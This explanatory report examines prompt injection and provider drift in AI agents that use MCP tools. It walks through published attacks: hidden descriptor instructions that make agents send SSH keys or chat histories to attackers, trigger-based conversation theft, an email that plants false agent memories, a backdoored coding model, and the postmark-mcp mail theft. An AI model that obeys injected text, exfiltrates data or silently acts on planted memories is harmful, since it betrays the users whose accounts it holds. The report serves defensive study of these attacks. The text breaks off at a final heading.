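# Prompt injection and provider drift as threats to AI agents that act through third-party tools

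## How an agent comes to act through someone else's tool

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, proposing a call to a tool and receiving the result until its task is done. Tools let the model read a mailbox, query a database or pay a bill, and often neither the agent's user nor its developer wrote them. A tool's provider, the party that runs or publishes it, can change it at any time. An agent that depends on such tools can go wrong in two ways. Prompt injection occurs when the model reads text containing a stranger's instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. Provider drift occurs when the provider changes a tool's description, network address or behaviour after the user has approved the tool.

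Most of the published research on these problems concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries.

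A program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an MCP server. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application that contains the model is the "host", and it opens one "client" for each server. Security researchers usually call the whole application the client, because it lists tools, asks for approval and sends calls. Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor are clients in this wider sense. A server can run on the user's own machine or on the provider's. Local code changes when someone installs a new version, but remote code can change between two calls without anything new arriving on the user's machine.

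### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "email the March invoice to the accountant" into a client with three servers: one for files, one for contacts and one for email.

The client sends each server a `tools/list` message, or uses a recent copy of the reply, which contains descriptors of the server's tools. In the current Model Context Protocol specification (*Tools*, 2026), a descriptor contains a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the arguments the tool accepts. The email tool might have the name `send_email`, a one-line description, and an input schema with fields for recipient, subject, body and attachment. The client merges the descriptors from all three servers into one list and gives it to the model along with the user's request.

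The model chooses a tool by reading this text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, that the protocol does not validate the description, and that the input schema also has description fields where a provider can write anything. For the invoice, the model probably needs three calls: find the file, look up the accountant's address, and send the message. It writes the first call as a tool name with arguments. This text is a proposed action that has not yet been carried out.

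The client intercepts the proposal and may ask the user to approve it. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that the client show the arguments before sending them, but it requires neither. Many users skip the approval step. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, noted that coding tools such as Cursor, Cline and Windsurf let people automate commands without approving each one. It also argued that people consult an assistant mostly about things at the edge of their expertise, where they would struggle to spot a subtle change in a command.

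After approval, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The provider's code runs and returns a result, which may be text, an image, a link or structured data. The client adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the conversation again before it proposes the next call. Once the contacts tool returns an address, the model copies it into a proposed call to `send_email`. When the email server reports success, the model tells the user that the invoice has been sent.

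### Where a third party can alter the next action

The model receives a tool's descriptor before any call takes place, so the text can influence the model even if that tool never runs. Prompt injection in a descriptor is called tool poisoning, a name from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). In one of the first public demonstrations, the company hid instructions in the descriptor of a tool for adding numbers. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even though it was using an email tool from a different, trusted server. An invoice could be sent to an attacker in the same way, even if the email provider is honest and the user had every reason to approve the email tool. The user may be unable to notice, because many clients show people a short summary of a tool while the model receives the full description.

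An attack can also arrive in the content of a tool's result, and the author of the harmful text may have no connection to the provider. A file tool returns whatever the file contains. A mail tool returns whatever anyone chose to send, so an attacker can "literally email your LLM and tell it what to do", as Willison (2025) put it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. According to *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of servers that turn hostile after a period of good behaviour, the host by default admits a server's response into the model's context as trusted input. The NSA instead advises treating each output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from an already vetted component.

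The model never reads the code behind the tool. A change to that code alters what an approved call does and, through the result the call returns, what the model proposes next. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recount that the email package postmark-mcp had fifteen clean releases before an update began copying the messages it processed to an unauthorized address. An invoice sent through such a tool would still reach the accountant, but a copy would also go to someone else, and the conversation between user and agent might contain nothing unusual.

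### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a command in the site's database. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command, whatever it contains.

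David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptors, the user's request and the results of earlier calls. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, nothing built into the model ensures that it treats the sentence as part of the CV rather than as an instruction.

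Developers can lower the chance that an injection works by training models to favour the user's instructions and by marking outside text as data. David C objects that these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not itself make one. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. His argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, and it is compatible with low failure rates. But an attacker can reword a message endlessly and needs only one version to work, which is why Willison dismisses products that advertise catching 95% of attacks.

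"Confused deputy" is an older security engineering term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies, and he advises developers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call. Microsoft's incident-response team observes that an injection against an agent can trigger an action, whereas one against a program that only summarises text can distort a summary.

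An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The attacker plants instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them to find the private data and send it out. The invoice agent meets all three conditions because it can read private files, receive mail from strangers and send mail. Even without `send_email`, it could leak information through a tool that fetches a web address or loads an image.

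MCP makes the combination easy to assemble by accident. A user can connect a calendar from one provider, a file store from another and a messaging tool from a third, none of them dangerous alone. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) concluded that the risk comes from the session as a whole, not from any single server. The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An attacker who wants to delete a file or misdirect a payment does not need an outward channel, only text that the agent will read and a tool that can do the damage.

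### Harm without an injected instruction

Even if a filter removed every malicious instruction from what the model reads, a changed tool could still turn a correct proposal into a wrong action. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a request to create a repository that specifies only a name, but 1.3.0 makes the repository public and 1.4.0 makes it private. A model that has read the 1.4.0 descriptor can therefore correctly omit the visibility setting when the user wants a private repository. If an operator rolls the server back before the call runs, or a load balancer sends the call to a machine still running 1.3.0, the user's private code goes into a public repository.

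Kim and Kang explain that a tool call carries a name and arguments but does not identify the descriptor that the model read or the code that will run, so the call doesn't show whether either has changed. They also found pairs of releases in which the relevant descriptor stayed identical while the code behind it treated the same call differently. In those cases, even rereading the descriptor would not have revealed the change.

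False data can do similar damage. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a server that returns genuine information about the wrong entity. In the invoice example, the contacts tool could return the working address of a different accountant. The reply would have the right format and contain no instructions, and the model would follow the user's request but send the invoice to the wrong firm.

Provider drift includes both malicious and careless changes. A rug pull is a malicious change in which a tool is harmless when the user approves it and becomes harmful later. The provider may have planned this from the start, or an attacker may have taken over an honest provider's server. Microsoft describes such a case in a finance department. The staff approve a third-party tool that checks suppliers' bank details. A later update adds hidden instructions to the tool's description without changing its name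 or visible summary. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent, acting within its permissions, gathers the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its call to the tool. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

Careless drift, which may well be the more common problem, can come from a new default, a bug fix, a move to another host or a rollback. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry, found that 40.6% of servers with more than one recorded version had changed in meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. It presented the registry's inability to describe change as a more acute problem for the ecosystem than exotic attacks. Behaviour can also change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) recorded drift on the provider's side while the version pin showed no change.

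A rug pull and a careless update can look identical to the client. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often make changes, "whether malicious or benevolent", to its capabilities or data access without a new approval, and that users often never learn of them. Intent matters more for testing, because a hostile provider can behave well until the review is over and then make the change, whereas a careless one has no reason to hide anything from a tester.

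### What each party is trusted with

The user lends the agent real authority, such as a mailbox login or permission to read a folder. The client holds the full conversation and is responsible for enforcing consent. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Architecture* (2026) also makes the host responsible for keeping servers apart. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers. That separation holds for direct traffic between servers, but the model can still carry information between them because it reads text from every server and writes arguments for every server. Trail of Bits showed how a hostile server can use the model as a relay.

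Users rely on the provider to describe the tool truthfully, run code that matches the description, return honest results and keep the arguments it receives confidential, but the protocol guarantees none of this. A provider can attach annotations to a tool, such as a read-only label, but the Model Context Protocol project notes that a server can apply that label and delete the user's files anyway. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, which leaves open how a client should decide which servers to trust and for how long. People who write the web pages, emails and documents that tools return have no authority over the agent, yet their words enter the same context as the user's.

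### Hashes, pinning and quarantine

A hash, or digest, is a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whether the input is a line or a book. Identical inputs always give identical hashes, and in practice changing even one comma gives a different hash, so a program can check whether two long texts match by comparing their hashes. A mismatch shows only that something changed. A poisoned descriptor still has a valid hash, and a hash of the description alone stays the same if the input schema changes.

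Software package managers already use hashes to tie a package's name to its exact contents. In MCP, the user consents to a tool's name, according to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), and a server can keep the name while changing everything else. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found that none of the six pieces of MCP software whose behaviour it could determine requests new approval when an approved tool's input schema widens.

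In descriptor pinning, the client stores the approved descriptor, or its hash, and refuses or flags the tool if the current descriptor differs. This can catch a change in what the model reads, but not a change in the provider's code that leaves the descriptor the same.

In session quarantine, the client responds to a failed check by blocking some or all tool calls or results in that session until someone has reviewed the cause. The Model Context Protocol project has described a milder measure, in which the client treats a session as tainted once a tool has exposed it to untrusted data and makes approvals stricter from then on.

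## Disclosed demonstrations and real incidents

Public demonstrations of these failures began in April 2025, five months after Anthropic introduced MCP. In most published cases, researchers attacked their own accounts and machines, and nobody else lost anything. The clearest exception is postmark-mcp, a malicious email package that outside users had already installed when a security company exposed it in September 2025.

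### Instructions in tool descriptors, April 2025

On 1 April 2025 Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, published two experiments with the Cursor editor. One produced the redirected emails described earlier. In the other, the researchers connected Cursor to a server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's descriptor contained instructions for the model to read two private files before doing the sum and to pass their contents to the server in an extra argument. The files held the settings for the user's MCP servers, which often include passwords for other services, and an SSH key, which is used to log in to remote machines. The agent read both files and sent their contents to the server.

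Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments even when expanded, so the user could not see the key in them. Invariant Labs announced no fix from Cursor. It advised client developers to show people the whole description, pin servers and tools by hash, and restrict data flow between servers. It also listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier among those susceptible, although both of its experiments used Cursor.

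Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) added a change to the tool's description after the user had approved it. The agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and to an attacker's server with a tool that returned a random fact. That tool's description was harmless when the user installed and approved it. On its second launch, the server supplied a different description, and the client did not ask the user to approve it again. The new description concerned the WhatsApp tool and led the agent to send the user's next message to the attacker's number, along with the chat history the agent had already loaded.

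The attack did not require the agent to call the fact tool, so isolating the attacker's code in a sandbox would not have stopped it. The user did have to approve the outgoing WhatsApp message, and the approval dialog contained everything needed to spot the theft. But the dialog identified the recipient only by phone number, and the user had to scroll far to the right, past a short greeting, to see the stolen text.

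On 9 April Invariant Labs added a test that needed no hostile server, only a WhatsApp message from the attacker to the target. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message, followed its instructions and leaked the user's contacts. The wording from the first test failed until the researchers disguised it as part of the WhatsApp tool's own output. The company suggested that models may learn in training to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, or that results stand out less in the text the model reads, but it tested neither explanation.

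Later that month, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described a descriptor that stays inactive until the user types a chosen trigger. The trigger can be an ordinary courtesy or a pattern that resembles a password or an account number. The model then sends the attacker the whole conversation up to that point. Because the harmful text is present from installation, a client that only compares old and new descriptors would find no difference. A tester who never typed the trigger would also find nothing wrong.

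### An altered configuration in Cursor, July 2025

The security company Check Point discovered CVE-2025-54136, a vulnerability in how Cursor remembered approvals (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). A Cursor project can include a file that lists MCP servers, with a name for each one and the command that starts it. Developers often share such files through a common code repository. Cursor asked for approval of each new entry, then tied that approval to the entry's name. If someone later replaced the command but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command without asking.

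The researchers first added an entry with a harmless command and approved it. They then replaced the command with one that gave them remote control of the machine and ran each time the user opened the project. Cursor started the command itself, without involving the language model. No tool descriptor had to change, so a check on descriptors alone would have missed the attack.

Check Point reported the vulnerability to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025, and they released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the vulnerability, but Check Point's tests confirmed that it was fixed and that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gave the severity score as 7.2 out of 10. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), from the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity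 institute, the attacker must be able to write to the shared repository or to files on the victim's machine. The attacker would therefore probably be a malicious colleague or someone using a stolen account. Check Point described its own proof of concept and reported no victims.

### The postmark-mcp package, September 2025

Postmark is a commercial service for sending email from software. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server on the public package registry npm, was secretly copying users' mail. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message, including passwords, invoices and internal memos, to an address on a domain that Koi linked to the package's developer.

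The server's code did the copying, so an agent using version 1.0.16 would have behaved correctly. According to Koi, nothing else in the package changed, so the descriptor would have matched the one the user approved.

Postmark said that it had no connection with the package and had never published an MCP server on npm. Koi found that the developer had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub and published it under the same name. Users had therefore trusted an impostor from the first release, so the incident is not simply a case of a legitimate tool that later became malicious.

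Nobody has published a count of the stolen messages. Koi's widely repeated figure of about 300 affected organisations is a guess based on 1,500 weekly downloads and the assumption that a fifth were in active use. Koi then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day per organisation, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000. Neither Koi nor Postmark named an affected organisation.

The package's fifteen clean releases may have covered a very short time, although Koi also described a tool that earns trust for months before it becomes malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency response team, dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi published eight days later, on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's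 removal at just over 1,643, which is little more than one week's downloads at the rate Koi gave.

OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations but left existing copies running. Postmark told users to remove the package, search their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

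This was a rug pull for users who installed an early version and then updated, because a harmless tool they had approved became harmful, but not for those who first installed 1.0.16, which was already malicious. The download figures do not separate the two groups. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026), a reference page from a company that sells controls for agents, treats the case as a bad package at first installation. Apart from postmark-mcp, it reports no publicly named victim of an MCP rug pull in production as of 19 April 2026.

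### Microsoft's two accounts from 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant instructions in the memory of AI assistants. The companies used links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt instructs the assistant to remember a particular company or website and recommend it later. Microsoft saw attempts against several assistants and noted that success varied by product and over time. Unlike laboratory tests, these attempts came from real businesses and targeted real users. However, the businesses wanted publicity, and the instructions came through a link rather than a tool.

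In a June 2026 finance case from Microsoft's incident-response team, a supplier-checking tool gathers unpaid invoices. The agent in this case runs on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building business agents. The manager responsible for the service reviews and approves the outside tool, but nobody does a separate security review. A developer later changes the tool's description, and the new text takes effect at once because the configuration does not require fresh approval for such changes. Every later step stays within the analyst's permissions, so the default settings may raise no alert.

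Microsoft calls this an "attack pattern" and says the techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". It gives no number of cases and, in line with its disclosure policy, no details of any affected organisation, so it is unclear whether the finance team is one real customer, several customers combined or an illustration. The account supports the claim that Microsoft has seen attacks of this type, but it does not include a named victim, which PolicyLayer looked for in April.

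Microsoft did not issue a patch because it believes the attack exploits no flaw in Copilot. It advised customers to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to the agent's instructions, to enable only the tools an agent needs, and to require human approval for actions such as sharing financial data outside the company.

### The four reports of July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) grouped four pieces of research that appeared in July. The headline is too strong, because only two of the teams attacked working agents. Another tampered with a model before use, and the fourth measured how often tools change.

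The security company Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, did not check whether a person had made the click that starts any of its nine built-in tasks. Another browser extension could forge the click and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. That extension needs access to the claude.ai website (The Hacker News, 2026). The user still sees an approval box in the default mode, but the task runs without one in the mode called "Act without asking".

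Manifold reported the problem to Anthropic in May. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed them as resolved. It had restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, but in Manifold's view it had not restricted which extensions could request them. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* dates version 1.0.80, which still had the flaws, to 7 July. The Hacker News unpacked that version, confirmed Manifold's finding and reported that no patch existed as of 14 July. The accounts mention no victims. The assistant carries out one of its own tasks and no tool has changed, so this is strictly neither prompt injection nor provider drift. It is relevant because the approval box was the only barrier left, and users could switch it off.

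The second attack on working agents used a single email. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, studied personal agents that keep notes about their user between sessions. If the attack works, the agent saves a false fact or preference in its memory, does not tell the user, and acts on it in a later session. The attacker cannot watch the victim's agent or try again, so the researchers trained a separate model to write the emails by practising on an imitation agent. In their tests the whole sequence usually succeeded, even against several existing defences.

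These agents can check mail on a timer without a user present, and few people read an agent's stored notes. The harm can therefore appear long after the email arrives, in a session where the only hostile text is in the agent's memory. The researchers used a real mail server with prepared inboxes. The Next Web reports that they also connected an inbox through Google's sign-in, and that their messages passed its spam filter. The inboxes were all part of the experiment, so no outside user was harmed.

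At the security company Semgrep, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues altered an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The Next Web reported that the work took about an hour and cost less than £75. After training on ten corrupted examples, the model produced code with a hidden vulnerability, even for requests that were not in its training data. An agent built on such a model could do harm even if its tools were trustworthy and the text it read contained no injected instructions, and checking the tools would not reveal the cause.

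The fourth item, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, measures changes to connectors, the ready-made links between these assistants and services such as Slack or Dropbox. The company tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 had changed, with 1,127 tool descriptions rewritten. On average, a change occurred somewhere in the collection every nine minutes. PromptArmor demonstrated no attack and did not identify any of the changes as malicious, but anyone looking for a rug pull would have to pick it out from routine changes at about this rate.

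### Browser agents after July

In August, at the Black Hat security conference, the company Zenity Labs took over five browser agents using ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, without the victim having to click on anything. Notebookcheck lists the agents as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge, and notes that Zenity had first shown the attack on Comet alone in March. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered research in which a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in five browser products, including Claude in Chrome. These results are harder to blame on one careless developer because products from competing companies failed in the same way.

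### Counts of injection attempts in the wild

News reports in 2026 often said that prompt injection was increasing outside the laboratory. One main source was a study that Google published in April. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month, for familiar injection phrases. They used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted its page, then checked the results by hand. Most initial matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

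Many of the remaining injections had aims other than theft. Some were pranks that told an AI to change its tone. Some came from website owners who wanted better summaries of their pages, or wanted assistants to recommend their business. Others tried to drive AI systems away, in one case by directing them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number that aimed to steal data and several that aimed to delete the reader's files. It judged these crude and unlikely to work, and concluded that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale".

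Google repeated the scan on different snapshots of the archive, and detections in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the starting count could have been a few dozen pages or thousands, and it did not say whether it had adjusted for differences in snapshot size. The search could miss unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and private email. Most importantly, the study counted text on web pages and did not measure whether any agent read or obeyed it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered the study together with a report from the same week by the security company Forcepoint, and described the open web as slowly filling with traps for agents. That description fits the trend in attempts, but a reader could easily mistake it for a trend in successful attacks.

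Another set of headlines comes from the security company Proofpoint. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reported that the company had watched criminals discuss, refine and advertise injection tools on closed forums, with some offered by subscription. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the same subject two weeks later. The advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has used them on a victim.

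### What case reports can and cannot show

One successful demonstration proves that a safeguard can fail. Check Point showed that Cursor kept trusting a command after it had been altered, and the developers could fix the fault once they knew the exact step where it occurred. A detailed case can also rule out prompt injection as the cause. In the postmark-mcp theft, the model followed no hostile instruction, so a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would still have sent the mail through the same server.

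Disclosed cases are a poor guide to how common such failures are. Researchers choose set-ups in which they expect an attack to work, and they seldom publish failed attempts. Invariant Labs, Koi, PromptArmor and Microsoft also sell products that address the dangers they describe. That is a reason to be careful with estimates such as Koi's figure of 300 organisations, but not to doubt the technical findings, many of which outsiders can check.

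Few victims have been named, which may mean that these attacks are rare or that they go unnoticed or unreported. A census of one MCP registry found no overt tool poisoning, which is consistent with rarity. But the attacks in this section leave the user with a normal-looking answer, and companies that discover a theft have reasons to keep quiet. Koi caught postmark-mcp because its software flagged a change in the package, not because a customer complained. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many tools were in use and how many never turned malicious, and no collection of incidents contains those numbers.

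## How often published tools change

Most attempts to measure how often tools change start from the official MCP registry, a public list where anyone can publish a server. An entry contains the server's name, version and a short description, along with a package to install, the web address of a server that the provider runs, or both. It does not contain the tool descriptors that a model reads. The registry checks that publishers control the names they use, but leaves security scanning of server code to others.

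### The whole registry in August 2026

For the census *Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It then held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version. For these, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and web addresses with those of the next version.

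Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three. Kraishan sorted the changes into additions, withdrawals and "silent" changes, in which every identifier stays the same while the text or the destination changes. Silent changes affected 40.6% of the servers. Most were probably less sinister than the label suggests, because any rewritten description counts, including one with a corrected typo. About nine tenths of the servers with a silent change (3,242) had rewritten descriptions.

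Counting only servers with more than one version also makes the registry look less stable than it is. The MCP Registry does not let publishers edit a version's details after publication, so a server with a single version cannot have changed its entry. About 21% of all 21,643 servers changed theirs.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. The data do not support Kraishan's conclusion that the median server had already changed on the day a user reviewed and installed it. The median leaves out every server that never changed, and the registry does not record when users install servers. The median would also be zero if publishers were correcting new entries within hours.

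### Moves to another host

The change closest to a rug pull was a move to a different host. Of the servers with several versions, 370 (4.2%) kept their registered name but changed their web address to one on another host. The share must be higher among remotely run servers, since locally installed servers have no web address to change.

Providers have ordinary reasons to move, such as switching hosting companies or replacing a free address on someone else's platform with their own domain. Kraishan calls most of the moves "surely routine migrations", but did not contact any of the servers or investigate individual cases, so this is a judgement about likely motives.

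*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed a random sample of 1,000 remote registry entries from 24 October to 24 November 2026. By the end of that period, 984 still listed the same address, six listed a different one, and ten had disappeared from the registry or no longer listed a usable address. Three of the six entries with a different address belonged to a single publisher, which looks more like a reorganisation than three separate hijackings. Another had only gained an extra parameter at the end of its address.

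The registry's records don't distinguish a migration from a takeover, because the registry doesn't check that a server's address belongs to the publisher. According to the MCP Registry's *remote servers* page, a publisher who logs in through GitHub proves control of a GitHub account, and one who uses a domain name proves control of that domain. A thief with the publisher's GitHub login would pass the same test as the publisher. Either way, the registry would show a new version with a new address. An attacker who broke into the server at the old address would leave no trace in the registry.

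### Drift and security weaknesses

Kraishan also ran a pattern-matching scanner over GitHub source code for 14,353 servers, of which 6,699 had several versions. Among those 6,699, servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one, so 2.96 times the odds means less than 2.96 times the risk. For example, if 6% of the other servers had a finding, about 16% of the servers with silent changes would have one.

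High-severity findings rarely indicate malice. Of the 1,599 servers with at least one such finding, 1,373 had settings that could expose them to the network without authentication, which is usually the result of carelessness. The scanner also raises many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. For command injection, where outside text can run as a command, only 17% were real. Correcting for these errors lowers the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%, but the odds ratio has not been corrected.

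The ratio also doesn't account for a project's size or age. Kraishan separately found more high-severity findings in larger and older projects. More code gives the scanner more chances to find a match, and an older project has had more time to change its entry, so some of the association could come from size and age alone. Kraishan attributes both the weaknesses and the frequent changes to immature development practices. Under either explanation, silent drift could help an auditor decide which servers to inspect first, since anyone can see it without reading the code. The ratio is not evidence that drift causes weaknesses, or that a provider who rewrites a description is probably hostile.

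### No overt tool poisoning

The scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. It looked for wording like that in the published demonstrations, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide an action from the user or read a file of passwords. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such poisoning is 0.027%, or about four servers in a sample of this size. Openly worded poisoning is therefore unlikely to be common in the registry, despite the impression that the many demonstrations can leave.

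The result is much weaker evidence about disguised poisoning. The scanner searches for known phrases, so it will miss an instruction that is obfuscated or uses unfamiliar words. It also read code on GitHub, not the descriptors that running servers return, so it would miss a provider that kept a clean public copy and sent users something else. Kraishan measured the scanner's accuracy for seven other kinds of weakness but could not do so for tool poisoning, because the scanner flagged no cases of it.

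The effective sample was also smaller than the reported sample. The scanner looks for poisoning patterns in tool descriptors, which it could extract from the source code of only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. If only those repositories count, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.09%. That is still low, but it applies to published code, not use, because the census gives the median server in the registry, which has one GitHub star, the same weight as a server with thousands of users.

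### Eighty-nine days of registry entries

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured the speed of change more directly, using 120 saved copies of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. For each copy, Bharti hashed each server's whole entry and, separately, its description. That description covers the server as a whole in at most 100 characters, so it is separate from the tool descriptors in which tool poisoning occurs.

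Of the servers listed on a given starting date, 11.9% had some change to their entry within 30 days, and 3.3% had a change to the description. Within 89 days, the figures were 19.1% and 6.9%, but these are based on servers listed in early May, when the registry was small.

These rates are much lower than a quick calculation would suggest. On a median day 1.465% of servers changed, and compounding that rate over 30 days gives

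1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%,

three times the measured share. The formula assumes that each day's changes fall on servers at random, whereas in fact the same servers changed again and again. Among 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals, three quarters never changed, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. A count of events, such as PromptArmor's figure of one connector change every nine minutes, therefore says little about the chance that a particular tool has changed since its user approved it.

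Suppose a security team has reviewed every description and has time to recheck 5% of the servers. Bharti tested how many of the servers that later changed the team would catch by choosing those that had changed most often in the past. One trial ranked servers on their first 44 days, and a second on their first 60. In the first trial, the top 5% included 19.3% of the servers whose descriptions later changed, and in the second 21.5%, counting only servers already in the registry at the time of the ranking. That is about four times better than chance, but it still misses about four in five of the servers that later changed.

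Past changes predict future ones. Of the servers that rewrote their description in the first half of the period, 13.8% did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But only 5% of servers had any earlier rewrite, so a ranking based on past rewrites can't distinguish among the other 95%. About half of the servers that later changed their description had not yet joined the registry when the ranking was made, and new servers change most often. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, changes to any part of the registry entry fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

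Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and sweeping the whole registry at regular intervals. In the last month of the study, about 39 descriptions changed each day. A weekly sweep of all 19,000 servers would add about 2,700 checks a day. The argument is convincing for registry descriptions, because anyone can download the full list and compare hashes easily. It is less convincing for live descriptors or behaviour, because an auditor has to contact each server to learn whether anything has changed, and a ranking that is right a fifth of the time might still save work.

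Bharti runs a commercial scanner of registry descriptions. Of the scanner's 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 (4.0%) concerned a description that the registry no longer published. In 368 cases, the publisher had rewritten the text after the verdict. The other 379 verdicts were out of date from the start, because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. Outsiders cannot check these counts because Bharti has not released the records.

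Bharti also used the saved copies to look for names that vanished and later returned, possibly under a new owner. This happened 778 times, and in 43 of those cases the entry came back altered. Most of the rest were probably brief faults in the registry or in the copying. The copies do not show whether a name changed owners, so even the 43 altered entries are not evidence of a takeover.

### Tool descriptors across releases

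In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the tool descriptors in 9,273 past versions of 515 servers from the package registry npm. Of the tools in a server's earliest version, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% were gone. The most common changes were rewording a tool's description and adding a new tool.

These figures cover each server's whole history, and those histories vary in length, so the figures can't be converted to a monthly rate. The sample also leaves out many packages, because the researchers started with 1,461 and kept only those they could still run. A user who installs such a package locally gets the changes only when upgrading. *SchemaCaps* examined a much smaller sample of 604 releases and also found changes to input schemas in real servers, but it explicitly does not estimate how common they are across the ecosystem.

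Remote servers often stopped working altogether. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 of them every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute the decline to failed deployments after incompatible updates. An agent would usually notice such a failure, but a tool's description or default can change without causing an error.

### The same calls for eleven weeks

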